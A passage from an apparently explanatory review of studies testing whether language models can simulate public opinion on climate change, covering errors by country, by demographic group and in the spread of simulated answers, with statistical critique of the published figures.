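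Two other studies suggest that models are less accurate for poorer countries. Powdthavee and Geiger's preprint cites Xia and colleagues' *Predicting Climate Policy Support with Large Language Models* (2025) for the finding that models predict support for climate policies better in countries that rank high on the Human Development Index, a UN measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. The preprint doesn't give the size of the difference. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict life satisfaction, rather than climate opinions, for 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models did worse than traditional statistical methods and made their largest errors in underrepresented settings.

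### What people believe about their compatriots

The result most favourable to the models comes from the 125-country study, *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026), published in October 2026 with substantial changes from an earlier preprint. The models estimated how willing people believe their compatriots are to pay for climate action, not how willing those compatriots are.

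People's own willingness to pay can be very different from what their compatriots guess. In Guinea, 83.6% of people said they would pay, but Guineans on average guessed that 39.7% of their compatriots would. In France, 51.1% said they would pay, and the average guess was 38.1%. Across all the countries, people's own willingness had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for their guesses about others. The guesses are therefore easier to predict, because a model can come close by answering about 40% for every country. Predicting them well is weak evidence that a model could estimate how many Guineans would pay themselves.

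For Argentina, Powdthavee and Geiger's fullest prompt included background figures on the country and stated that 62.2% of Argentines were willing to contribute 1% of their income and another 14.3% would contribute less. The model then had to estimate how willing Argentines believed each other to be. Argentines' actual average estimate was about 38%.

The table compares the models' performance when given only the country's name and when given all this information. Errors are in percentage points. The last column shows how much higher the estimate was, other things being equal, when a country's real willingness was 10 points higher. Its figures are the published coefficients, converted from standard deviations to percentage points.

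| Model | Error, name only | Correlation, name only | Error, all data | Correlation, all data | Rise per 10 points of willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | −0.11 | 5.1 | 0.51 | 2.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 0.10 | 6.8 | 0.55 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | −0.12 | 13.6 | 0.70 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 0.04 | 14.9 | 0.70 | 9.7 |
| *Real survey* | | | | | *4.7* |

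When the prompt gave only a country's name, none of the four models' estimates correlated with the real differences between countries, even though Claude's average error was only 7.6 points. Adding age, education, religion, income, inequality and temperature made almost no difference. The correlations rose only when the prompt included the country's real willingness to pay, and they fell back to about zero when the researchers removed that figure from the full prompt.

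With all the data, Claude's error was 5.1 points, slightly lower than the 5.4 points from guessing the worldwide average of 41.3% for every country. A regression that used only real willingness had an error of 4.0 points. Ranking the countries by the willingness figure in the prompt would have beaten all four models, since that figure correlates with the real answers at 0.73.

In the preprint, Claude appeared to match a regression, with an error of 4.6 points against the regression's 4.8. In the published version, which compares the two on the 113 countries with complete data, Claude's error is 4.5 points and the regression's is 3.9, though the difference could be due to chance.

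The preprint also reported a correlation of 0.77 for Claude, which is higher than the 0.51 in the table but compares predicted and real *gaps*. Each gap is a country's real willingness minus its people's belief about others. Both gaps include real willingness, so they correlate even if the prediction is worthless. The published standard deviations imply that a model that guessed 41.3% for every country would have scored about 0.82.

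Still, these comparisons are somewhat unfair to the models, because the worldwide average and the regression both come from the survey's own results, and nobody trained the models on those for this task. Assuming that people judge their compatriots correctly would have produced an average error of 28.7 points. The models came much closer, so their estimates reflected the general tendency to underestimate other people's willingness to pay. That tendency is useful to capture, but it doesn't help distinguish between countries such as Guinea and France.

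The models also differed in how they used the willingness figure. Powdthavee and Geiger conclude that Claude and Llama gave it about the right weight, which is true when measured in standard deviations, but in percentage points only Llama did. Claude's estimates varied about half as much between countries as people's real beliefs, which kept its errors small but meant it missed countries where beliefs were far from the average. GPT-4o mini and Gemini followed the figure too closely, and GPT-4o mini's error rose from 9.0 to 13.8 points when it received the figure along with the country's name.

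### Estimating willingness without a survey

The one figure the models needed was the share of people who would pay, which isn't available for a country that has never had a climate survey. Powdthavee and Geiger therefore tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 could estimate it from a country's name and background data.

The estimates were wrong by 34.7 points on average and had almost no correlation with the real figures (−0.05). Guessing 70% for every country would have given an error of roughly 10 points. Some of the errors must have been large underestimates, because real willingness averaged about 70%, and an overestimate from that level can be at most 30 points. When the researchers gave these estimates back to the model as though they were survey results, its error in predicting people's beliefs about others rose from 8.5 points to 17.4, and the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.08.

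This finding is the most relevant to anyone hoping to use a model where there is no survey, because it concerns people's own willingness to act. However, it comes from a single test of one small model. Three of the four models in the main study were also their developers' smaller and cheaper ones, and a stronger model might do better. The preprint presented the method as an alternative to costly surveys in resource-rich countries and a complement to them elsewhere. The published paper concludes that the method cannot replace surveys where people's own willingness is unknown.

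### Could the models have memorised the survey?

The survey results came out in February 2024. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash were all trained on text from after that date, so they could in principle have repeated the published figures. Powdthavee and Geiger told the models not to use remembered survey results, but this doesn't prove that the models followed the instruction.

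In one of several checks, they named the survey and encouraged the models to recall its figures. Claude's answers were wrong by 8.0 points, no better than its guesses from a country's name. In another, they compared versions of the same model family from before and after the survey results were published. Claude 3 Haiku, whose training text ends six months before the results came out, had an error of 7.3 points, compared with 8.3 for the later Claude Haiku 4.5. The older Llama model also did slightly better than the newer one.

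They also swapped the names of rich and poor countries while leaving the other data in place, and the errors hardly changed. A model that had memorised a figure for each country should have done much worse. When they instead replaced high willingness figures with low ones and low with high, all four models' errors grew.

Together, these checks make it unlikely that the models memorised this survey. The survey's website may also have made memorisation less likely, since it shows a country's figures only when a visitor hovers over a map or builds a ranking. Powdthavee and Geiger can't inspect the training text, so they can't exclude memorisation completely, but the models had little success that it could explain. The name swap also points to a weakness, because if replacing a rich country's name with a poor one's makes no difference, the model is applying one rule to a number without using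 anything from its training about the country.

### Error, income and internet use

In the preprint, Powdthavee and Geiger found that all four models tended to make smaller errors for countries with higher internet use and income. A straight-line fit to internet use explained 8% to 24% of the variation in error between countries (R-squared), depending on the model, and a fit to income explained 11% to 27%. The fit to income therefore left at least 73% of the variation unexplained, and many poor countries must have had smaller errors than some rich ones.

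The poorest countries can be at a large disadvantage even when R-squared is modest, because R-squared measures how closely countries cluster around the fitted line, not how steep the line is. Gemini's errors had the strongest correlation with income, at −0.52. They averaged about 15 points, with a standard deviation of about 8. The line would therefore predict an error of about 19 points for a country one standard deviation poorer than average, about 11 for a country equally far above the average, and the largest errors for the poorest countries.

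Powdthavee and Geiger attributed the pattern to a shortage of training text about poorer countries. The published figures suggest another explanation, at least for Gemini. Its estimate of what people believe about each other's willingness to pay rose by nearly 10 points for every 10 points of real willingness, about twice as much as it should have. Guinea's real willingness is 32.5 points higher than France's, so Gemini would tend to put Guineans' beliefs about each other roughly 31 points above those of the French, when the real difference is 1.6 points. If people in other poor countries are also unusually willing to pay, Gemini will make larger errors there even if its training text contains as much about them as about France.

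The errors by continent don't fit a simple shortage of text either. Claude was most accurate in Europe and least accurate in Asia, while Llama was most accurate in Europe and Africa and least accurate in South America. The published paper leaves the analysis of income and internet use out of its results and discussion. It says that neither its design nor earlier work can show whether the errors come from a shortage of data or from a distorted picture of poorer countries.

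### Differences within Europe

Models simulated European opinion well in these comparisons, and in Qu and Wang's test they were nearly as accurate for Sweden as for the United States. But results from one Western European country don't reliably show how models perform across the rest of the continent. In *United in Diversity*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tested models on all 27 EU countries by asking them to predict the results of the June 2024 European Parliament elections. They questioned the main model, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, before the vote, so its training text couldn't have included the results.

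The researchers built profiles from 26,047 eligible voters who had taken part in an EU survey a year earlier. Each profile included age, gender, education, occupation, class, type of area, interest in politics, left-right position and attitudes to the EU. In the prompt, the researchers listed the competing parties and asked whether the person would vote, and for which party.

GPT-4-Turbo's predictions were poor overall. It predicted an average turnout of 83%, when the real average was 49%. It correctly predicted the winning party in 11 of the 27 countries, and its average error in vote share ranged from 7 to 15 points across countries. The errors were larger for parties that were neither green nor left-wing. GPT underestimated support for right-wing extremists in Germany, according to LMU Munich's *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls* (2024).

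Predictions of both turnout and vote shares were more accurate for Western countries with widely used languages than for Eastern European countries with Slavic languages. Part of the turnout gap probably arises because a model that predicts high turnout everywhere will be most accurate where turnout is high, even if it has no information about the country. That doesn't explain the larger errors in party vote shares for Eastern Europe. Llama 3.1 showed a similar pattern, with even higher predicted turnout but smaller errors in vote shares. Mistral 7B, a small French model, couldn't complete the task.

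Prompting in the local language did not solve the problem. Von der Heyde and colleagues compared English and local-language prompts in five countries. Turnout predictions were worse in the local language, except in Poland, where they were already bad in English. English prompts predicted vote shares better in Germany and Sweden but slightly worse in France and Poland. Leaving out political attitudes made predictions worse in every language. Qu and Wang's predictions also got worse when they left out environmental attitudes.

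Voting is a different subject from climate policy, and Europeans' votes also depend on local parties that a model may know little about. Still, EU officials should not treat a model's accuracy on German or Swedish opinion as evidence that it can represent Slovaks or Bulgarians.

### Countries with no survey to check against

The Global Climate Change Survey covered 125 countries, including some that pollsters often miss, such as Afghanistan. According to a summary of *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, the paper that reported the results, these countries contain 92% of the world's population and produce 96% of its emissions. The remaining 8% of the population is more than 600 million people. At least 68 of the UN's 193 member states are outside the survey, though some may appear in the UN's own climate survey or the World Values Survey.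 Researchers cannot use these surveys to measure a model's error in a country that none of the three covers.

One survey is also not enough to check a model on a specific policy. *The public's views on climate policies in seven large global south countries* (2025) describes survey work in the global south as still limited. Its own survey covered 8,400 people in Chile, Colombia, India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. Respondents agreed that climate change was urgent, but gave much lower priority to climate policies when the questions mentioned trade-offs. A model that correctly reported strong support for climate action in Kenya could still be badly wrong about support for a carbon tax there. Checking this would take a survey in Kenya that asked about the tax and its costs.

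## Which groups of Americans do the models get wrong on climate?

Language models understate very conservative Americans' support for climate action. This is the largest error that researchers have measured for a broad group. The models also make the difference between women and men too small. The two main studies disagree about whether the models understate or overstate Black Americans' climate concern. Both studies compare simulated answers with Climate Change in the American Mind, the survey by Yale and George Mason universities. They show the direction of the errors, which Qu and Wang's matching scores do not.

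### Profiles with and without climate attitudes

*Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?* (Lee, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against the survey's 2017 and 2021 waves. Some of the profiles given to the models contained only demographic traits such as age, gender and ethnicity. Others also included how important global warming was to the person, how often they discussed it with family and friends, and whether they knew that scientists agree about it.

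When given only demographic traits, the models reproduced presidential votes well but not opinions on global warming. In their simulated responses, nearly everyone believed global warming was happening, when the real figure was about 73%, according to a 2024 summary from the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication. Lee and colleagues, quoted in Splinter's *Why Ask People What They Think About Climate Change*, wrote that the models "seem to assume a universal belief in global warming".

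GPT-4 did better when it was also given the three climate attitudes, predicting people's answers correctly between 53% and 91% of the time across the beliefs and attitudes tested. Splinter reports that its best score on whether global warming is happening was 85% when the only options were yes and no, and 75% when "don't know" was also an option.

These scores are less impressive than they look. If 73% of people say yes, answering yes for everyone is right 73% of the time. If the other 27% divide equally between "no" and "don't know", as they did in the April 2026 survey, leaving out the people who don't know would raise that score to about 84%. On this rough estimate, all the information in the profile raised GPT-4's score by only a point or two.

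Even when the profiles included the attitudes, GPT-4 understated how many Black Americans believe that global warming is happening. The study's preprint, *Can Large Language Models Capture Public Opinion about Global Warming?* (Lee, Peng and colleagues, 2023), describes this as underestimating their worry, while the published abstract refers more broadly to their opinions about global warming. Part of the error may not be specific to Black Americans, because in both years GPT-4 answered "no" more often than the real public when given these profiles.

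### Errors by group in six models

Kim and colleagues used more recent models and left climate attitudes out of the profiles. They simulated 978 people who had taken part in the survey wave that Leiserowitz and colleagues ran from 11 to 22 December 2024. They used two large commercial models (GPT-4o and GPT-5) and four small models that researchers can run themselves (Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-4 and Gemma 3).

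Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate how the error changes with one trait when the others stay the same. The error is positive when a model overstates support for climate action. Separate regressions on the real and simulated answers show where each error comes from.

| Group | Compared with | Real difference | Simulated difference | Error | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
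| Women | Men | +0.043 | +0.021 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Black | White | +0.025 | +0.055 | +0.030 | Yes |
| Hispanic | White | +0.044 | +0.033 | −0.011 | No |
| Very liberal | Moderate | +0.115 | +0.097 | −0.018 | No |
| Liberal | Moderate | +0.091 | +0.061 | −0.029 | Yes |
| Conservative | Moderate | −0.121 | −0.111 | +0.010 | No |
| Very conservative | Moderate | −0.177 | −0.254 | −0.077 | Yes |
| Higher income | One bracket lower | −0.007 | +0.007 | +0.015 | Yes |
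| Religious | Not religious | −0.039 | −0.021 | +0.018 | No |

Very conservative people are less supportive of climate action than moderates, but the models exaggerated the difference by more than 40%. They halved the difference between women and men and roughly doubled the difference between Black and White respondents. They also predicted that support rises slightly with income, though the survey answers showed no clear relationship. Age had a small effect on the error, which was about 0.025 lower for a 75-year-old than for a 25-year-old, because the models predicted that older people care slightly less and the survey showed no clear trend.

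The published figures don't match the paper's description of its scale, on which each question runs from 0 for the lowest answer to 1 for the highest. Real answers to the four-option worry question have a standard deviation of 1.03, or a variance of about 1.06. Four options span three steps, so rescaling should divide the variance by 9, giving 0.118. The published variance is 0.0425, which is what dividing by 25 gives. Kim and colleagues seem to have treated every question as if it had six options, which span five steps, and the regression results fit this too. If so, an error of 0.077 is nearly 0.4 of a step on the worry scale, 0.030 is 0.15 of a step and 0.021 is about 0.1.

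Each error in the table is relative to a comparison group. The figure for women means that their error was 0.021 lower than that of otherwise similar men, although Kim and colleagues describe it as an underestimate. Simulated averages were above the real ones on 16 of the 20 questions, and the published averages imply an overall error of about +0.033. On that basis, the models overstated women's support by roughly 0.02 and men's by roughly 0.04, but understated very conservative people's support by about 0.03.

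These errors are small compared with the models' mistakes about individuals. All the traits in the regression together explain only about 2% of the variation in those mistakes. Errors in group averages still matter when comparing groups, but correcting them would do little to make a simulated person resemble the real one.

Some of the smallest errors may also be artefacts of the data, which include a few answers that weren't among the options, such as a 6 on the four-option worry question. The spread of GPT-5's answers on whether global warming is happening is consistent with about 2% of them being outside the options. Kim and colleagues did not preregister their analysis or correct for the number of comparisons, and they call the results exploratory.

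### Where the six models agree

The error for women relative to men was negative in all six models, the only demographic pattern that Kim and colleagues found in every model. The overestimate for Black respondents is therefore an average across the models, not all of which showed it.

All six models made the gender difference in concern too small, because the error for women minus the error for men was negative in each. A model that ignored gender completely would also produce a negative difference. It would give the same answers for women and men with otherwise identical profiles, and because real women are more concerned, its error for women would be 0.043 lower than its error for men. The six models may therefore have ignored gender or given it too little weight, and their agreement doesn't show that they share a stereotype of women.

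The models' errors differed much more for ideology. Relative to moderates, Llama 3 overstated conservatives' support by 0.075, while GPT-5 understated it by 0.027. The real difference between conservatives and moderates was −0.121, so these errors imply simulated differences of about −0.046 for Llama 3 and −0.148 for GPT-5. Llama 3 reproduced less than 40% of the real difference, and GPT-5 exaggerated it by about a fifth. Their errors for liberals also had opposite signs.

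Llama 3 missed political differences on whether global warming is happening, answering that it is for every profile, including the very conservative ones. GPT-4o usually varied its answers more, but it gave the same answer for every profile about how often they hear about global warming in the media. GPT-4o and GPT-5 had similar errors for most groups, so a model's developer or size may matter. The study can't separate the two, because both large models came from OpenAI and the other four models were small.

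Replacing Llama 3 with GPT-5 could reverse the sign of the apparent error for conservatives, even with the same profiles and survey. An average over all six models would hide this, since the combined error for conservatives was only +0.010.

### Gender among Black Americans

In the survey, White and Hispanic women reported more concern than men in the same group, but Black women reported slightly less than Black men. In the models' simulated responses, women were more concerned than men in all three groups. The models therefore got the direction of the gender difference wrong for Black people, and they made the difference too small for White and Hispanic people.

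In separate regressions for each race, the error for women relative to men was −0.030 among White respondents and +0.042 among Black respondents. The estimate for Black respondents has a standard error of 0.021, so it is barely statistically significant. A regression covering everyone gives stronger evidence, with a difference of 0.073 between the two gender errors and a standard error of 0.023. That regression tests 33 combinations of race with another trait, so one or two should look significant by chance. The result for Black women would be borderline even under a strict correction for all 33.

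It is less certain that Black women in the United States are less concerned about climate change than Black men. If the models added about as much concern for Black women as they did for women in general, the survey's difference between Black women and men would be about −0.02. With only 105 Black respondents, a difference that small could easily be chance. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that the survey found a gender difference among White Americans but not among Black Americans, and that the models applied it to both. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which gender, education and party predict support for climate policy differently across racial groups.

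The most striking average errors were for very conservative Black Americans, at −0.19 for men and +0.05 for women. On the worry scale, −0.19 is almost a full step, as if the models had answered "not very worried" for men who were somewhat worried.

Very few people are behind these averages. About 9% of the whole sample was very conservative, and the same share of 105 Black respondents would be about ten people. The paper doesn't give the number of men and women, but its averages reveal the proportions. The error for all very conservative Black respondents was −0.155. If w is the share who were women,

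−0.19 × (1 − w) + 0.05 × w = −0.155, so w ≈ 0.15.

That fits one woman out of seven people, or two out of thirteen, so the result for very conservative Black women describes one or two women. Each answered 20 questions, and six models simulated her answers. Two women can therefore produce up to 240 errors, but that doesn't make them representative of anyone else.

Kim and colleagues used the usual safeguard of calculating standard errors by respondent instead of by answer. This works poorly when a result depends on one or two people, because the regression can fit their answers almost perfectly, leaving too little variation to estimate the uncertainty well. The reported significance of the gender difference among very conservative Black respondents is therefore unreliable. So is the opposite result among very conservative Hispanic respondents, where the error was +0.10 for men and −0.14 for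 women. By the same calculation as before, this group had only about a dozen respondents.

The underestimate for very conservative Black men has somewhat better support. Relative to Black moderates, the error for all very conservative Black respondents, most of whom were men, was −0.203 (standard error 0.063). Some underestimate is likely, but its size is uncertain. Combining ten survey waves would bring the group to about a hundred people but would mix opinions from about five years.

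### Do the models overstate or understate Black Americans' concern?

Black Americans tend to be more concerned about climate change than other Americans. In a September 2023 poll of 1,001 registered voters, 88% of Black voters were concerned to some degree, compared with 78.4% of all voters and about 76% of White voters, according to Brookings' *Black voters are more concerned about climate change than the national average*. A model that gives Black Americans the average American's views would therefore understate their concern.

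Lee and colleagues found an underestimate for Black Americans, while Kim and colleagues found an overestimate. Kim and colleagues suggest that both results can be right because "Black males are underestimated while Black females are overestimated". The overall result would then depend on how many Black men and women were in each sample.

Their own figures don't support this. If the average error was about +0.033 for White respondents, it was about +0.06 for comparable Black respondents. Women's error was 0.042 higher than men's, so with roughly equal numbers of each, the models overstated support by about 0.04 for Black men and 0.08 for Black women. The figure for men could be off by about 0.03 either way, but it would still be positive. If the models overstated support in both groups, no mix of men and women can produce an underestimate. Both studies also used nationally representative samples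 from the same survey series, so the mix is unlikely to have differed much.

In the paper's regression with 33 combinations, the coefficient for being Black is −0.089, which seems to contradict this. But that estimate is for a politically moderate man aged zero who lives in the West and has values for education and income below the lowest categories. For a man of average age living in the South, the other coefficients cancel most of it. The remaining difference is relative to White men, whose support the models also overstated.

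A better explanation is that the studies used different profiles. Lee and colleagues found an underestimate for Black Americans when the profiles included climate attitudes, which Kim and colleagues left out. When Lee and colleagues used only demographic traits, the models portrayed nearly everyone as believing in global warming, so they can't have understated Black Americans' belief by much. The two studies may therefore not conflict on belief when the profiles are similar.

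It is less clear why adding climate attitudes would lower the estimate for Black Americans in particular. Perhaps some Black respondents believed in global warming but seldom discussed it, or did not know how much scientists agree about it. A model that relied heavily on their answers on those two points would wrongly predict that they did not believe in global warming. Comparing GPT-4's errors for Black and White people with the same three attitudes would test this.

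Kim and colleagues also found that whether the error was larger for Black or White respondents depended on how much of the profile the prompt included. When the prompt gave only race, the error was 0.076 lower for Black respondents than for White respondents, but with full profiles it was 0.030 higher. Both tests used the same models and survey, so neither newer models nor a change in public opinion can explain the reversal. The race-only test was much smaller, though, with five random samples of 100 people.

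A model can have a lower error for Black respondents than for White respondents and still overstate Black respondents' concern. If a model described every voter in the Brookings poll as concerned, it would overstate concern by 12 points among Black voters and by about 24 among White voters. The race-only result could have arisen in the same way, so it shows that the profile matters but doesn't confirm the underestimate found by Lee and colleagues.

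Other differences between the studies may contribute. Lee and colleagues tested two older OpenAI models, while Kim and colleagues tested six newer models, not all of which produced the overestimate. Lee and colleagues also reported an error for belief and worry, whereas Kim and colleagues averaged 20 questions, including several on policies such as carbon taxes and renewable energy. A model could underestimate how many Black Americans think global warming is happening and still overestimate their support for those policies. Running the six newer models with the three climate attitudes added, and reporting each question separately, would show which of these differences matters most.

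No general correction, upward or downward, is safe for now. Raising every simulated estimate for Black Americans because of the 2024 result could make the error worse if the model is newer and the profile includes only demographics.

### Do the models shrink the differences between groups?

Kim and colleagues conclude that models understate the differences in climate opinion between groups of Americans, making less concerned groups look more concerned and more concerned groups look less so. They base this partly on a chart of many small groups, in which the simulated averages tend to be too high for groups with low real averages and too low for groups with high ones.

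Even a perfect model could produce this pattern, because of regression to the mean. Suppose 40 groups of Americans all have a true average of 2.75 on the four-point worry scale, and a survey interviews ten people from each. Individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.03, so a group's measured average would typically be about 0.33 away from 2.75 by chance. A model that correctly estimated 2.75 for every group would seem to overstate worry in groups whose measured average happened to be low and understate it in groups whose measured average happened to be high.

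The effect gets weaker as groups get larger. If a model knew every group's true average, the slope of its estimates against the measured averages would be

slope = V / (V + s²/n),

where V is the variance of the true averages, s the standard deviation of individual answers and n the number of people surveyed in each group. Suppose the true averages have a standard deviation of 0.3. With ten people per group the slope is about 0.46, so the model's estimates seem to cover less than half the real differences. With 100 people per group it is about 0.89. The real survey also has large groups, and averaging over 20 questions reduces some of the chance variation, so this doesn't show that the compression in the chart is all an illusion. It does mean that the chart exaggerates it.

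A similar problem affects the search for the group with the largest error. Dividing the sample by four racial categories, two genders and five levels of ideology gives 40 groups, many of them tiny. The group with the most extreme measured error will usually be one where chance added to the true error. The true error for very conservative Black men is therefore probably closer to zero than the measured −0.19.

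Comparisons between broad groups avoid most of this, and they don't show the models shrinking differences across the board. The models shrank the difference between women and men but widened the one between Black and White respondents. They also widened the difference between very liberal and very conservative respondents by about 20%, from 0.292 in the real data to 0.351 in the simulation. If the models pulled every group towards the average, very conservative people would look more concerned than they are.

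The simulated answers varied less overall than the real ones. The ratio of simulated to real variance averaged 0.72 and was below 1 on 19 of the 20 questions, ranging from 0.49 for the scientific consensus to 1.14 for regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant. Yet demographic traits explained about 38% of the variation in the simulated answers and only 23% in the real ones, after allowing for differences between questions and models. These figures imply that the variation between demographic groups was about as large in the simulation as in reality. Most of the missing variation was among people with the same demographic traits.

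## Do simulated publics look more worried and more agreed than real ones?

Simulated publics usually contain too little disagreement. Researchers have found this with several generations of models and on many topics, including climate. The evidence that they are also too worried about climate change is weaker. It is fairly good for questions about whether global warming is happening and how concerned people are, but some models have underestimated support for climate action that had a price.

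### Three errors in one small country

In a hypothetical country, 80% of people belong to a majority group and 20% to a minority. Climate change concerns 75% of the majority and 45% of the minority, so it concerns 69% of the whole country (0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 45). A simulation of this country can get the overall level of concern wrong, leave out disagreement within the groups, or misjudge the difference between them. The table compares the actual country with three faulty simulations.

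| Public | Majority concerned | Minority concerned | Topline | Gap between groups | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 75% | 45% | 69% | 30 points | 1.00 |
| Both groups 10 points too concerned | 85% | 55% | 79% | 30 points | 0.78 |
| Everyone gives their group's commonest answer | 100% | 0% | 80% | 100 points | 0.75 |
| Each group moves halfway to the average | 72% | 57% | 69% | 15 points | 1.00 |

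When everyone gives their group's most common answer, the overall share who are concerned is 11 points too high, and nobody in the minority appears concerned. The overall share is almost the same in the simulation where both groups are 10 points too concerned. A user who saw only 79% or 80% could not tell which error had occurred, even though subtracting 10 points would fix the second simulation and barely improve the first.

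Pulling each group halfway to the overall average leaves that average correct. But it overstates the minority's concern by 12 points and understates the majority's by 3, because the average is already close to the majority.

### Where the variance goes

The variance ratio in the last column also hides a lot. Statisticians split the total variance of a set of answers into a part within groups and a part between them:

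total variance = Σ w σ² + Σ w (m − M)², summed over all groups,

where w is a group's share of the population, σ² the variance of answers inside it, m its average and M the average for everyone. Count a concerned person as 1 and anyone else as 0. In the real country the part within groups is 0.1995 and the part between them is 0.0144, so knowing someone's group accounts for less than 7% of the variation in concern.

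When the simulation gives everyone their group's most common answer, the variance within groups is zero and the variance between groups is 0.16, eleven times the real value. Total variance is still 75% of the real figure. A ratio of simulated to real variance of 0.75 can therefore describe a public in which nobody disagrees with anyone in their own group. The same ratio can also arise when the simulation only overstates concern, for example by 10 points in both groups.

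The same formula works if each profile counts as a group. Real people who share a profile still disagree, but a model that answers once per profile, without randomness, has zero variance within profiles, no matter how much it has learned about those people. If profiles explained a quarter of the real variance and the model returned each profile's exact average, its variance ratio would be 0.25.

In practice a model has to pick one of the listed answers, which turns small differences between profiles into whole steps on the scale. This restores some variance, but in the wrong place. For the five models that Kim and colleagues ran at a temperature of zero, the method also guaranteed some loss of variance. Their ratio of 0.72 for climate therefore combines that loss with the models' own errors, and it doesn't mean that 72% of Americans' disagreement survived.

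### Too little disagreement with the randomness left on

Models' answers also vary too little when they are sampled at random, so the method isn't the whole explanation. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the profiles, including party and ideology, of 7,530 people from the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. For each profile, the model rated feelings towards groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants 30 times, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

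Every simulated average was within one standard deviation of the real one, and the groups came out in nearly the right order. But the simulated ratings varied much less than the real ones, especially for racial and religious groups.

The study also examined how much more warmly partisans feel towards their own side than towards the other. On this measure, simulated partisans were too hostile to the other side and too similar to one another. The average difference was 47.4 points in 2012. By 2016 and 2020 it had grown by 7.8 points among real partisans, with a standard deviation of 31.4, and by 12.5 points among simulated partisans, with a standard deviation of 16.1. The simulated variance was therefore about 0.26 times the real variance.

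A researcher who planned a survey from those simulated figures would conclude that 33 partisans were enough for a 99% chance of detecting the growth, when the real figures call for about 300. The simulation also distorted the links between traits and opinions. Forty-eight percent of the regression coefficients that Bisbee and colleagues estimated from the simulated answers differed significantly from the real ones, and about a third of those had the wrong sign. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) point out that the simulation did even worse without party and ideology, and that later researchers have nonetheless tended to cite the study as a success for language models.

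Simulated opinion depends heavily on how the model is asked. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) used 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans and grouped the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini answer each question 20 times as a member of each group. They also asked it, in a single request, what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

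GPT-4o-mini estimated how divided a group was much more accurately when it gave percentages than when it role-played answers. The role-played answers had a standard deviation 0.423 lower than the real ones on average, a large gap given that the standard deviation of answers to a yes-or-no question can't exceed 0.5. When the model gave percentages, the standard deviation was 0.042 too high, about a tenth of that error. The percentages also produced averages closer to the real ones in 73% of the 1,680 combinations of group and question. The survey results came out seven months before the model's training data ends, so its training data may include some of them.

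### Pew's digital twins

The Pew Research Center, whose polls many of the earlier studies used as their benchmark, ran the most prominent test of 2026, using what its researchers call digital twins. According to *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026), Pew gave a language model the demographic profile and earlier survey answers of each member of its panel and asked it to complete new questionnaires as that person. This gave the model more information about each person than the profiles in most climate studies do. Pew then compared the twins' answers with those of the real people by race, age and party.

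*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the twins estimate the public mood poorly and are especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter on the results, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. These conclusions are about opinion polling in general, so they don't establish the size or direction of any error on climate questions.

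A model that always chooses a group's most common answer can produce both near-universal agreement and exaggerated differences between groups. The effect depends on whether the groups have the same majority answer. If 75% of one group and 45% of another are concerned, the simulated gap is 100 points instead of 30. If the figures are 75% and 55%, both groups appear unanimously concerned and the real 20-point gap disappears. Llama 3's unanimous "yes" on global warming in the study by Kim and colleagues is an example of the second case.

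Under this mechanism, errors are largest for the most evenly divided groups. In the example, the majority's figure is off by 25 points and the minority's by 45. This may partly explain Pew's large errors for Republicans and Black adults on questions where those groups are more divided than others, but confirming it would take a question-by-question comparison.

An earlier test by the polling firm Verasight and the data journalist G. Elliott Morris found a similar weakness. The error averaged about 8 points for core demographic groups and reached 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of President Trump, according to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025).

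### How much of an opinion follows from the profile

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) measured exaggeration by comparing eta-squared, the share of total variance that lies between groups, for real and simulated people. It tested two versions each of Claude and Llama on questions from the World Values Survey and the General Social Survey, a long-running American study.

Political views explained about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the simulated variation. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% and 60–69%. On the American questions, the gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically 1.3 to 4.1 times too large, depending on the model. Larger models did no better than small ones. The overall results were still close to the real ones, at least when the models gave percentages for each answer.

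The typical exaggeration is less certain than these extremes. Chen and colleagues simulated only about 100 people per question but calculated the human share from the full survey. Dividing 100 people at random into seven political groups produces an eta-squared of about 0.06 by chance, since the expected value is (7 − 1) / (100 − 1). The median excess on the American questions was between 0.03 and 0.10, so noise could account for a good part of it, though it can't explain a jump from 1.5% to 67%. Noise also widens the gap between the highest and lowest of several small groups.

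Eta-squared also rises when the gaps between groups are right but the people within each group agree too much, so a high value doesn't prove that the gaps are too wide. Roughly that combination occurred in the climate study by Kim and colleagues.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) altered one demographic field of a profile at a time and found that the models reacted to every field they received, in ways that the human data did not support. The simulated support for climate action that rose with income looks like an example, since the real survey showed no clear relationship.

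### Belief in climate misinformation

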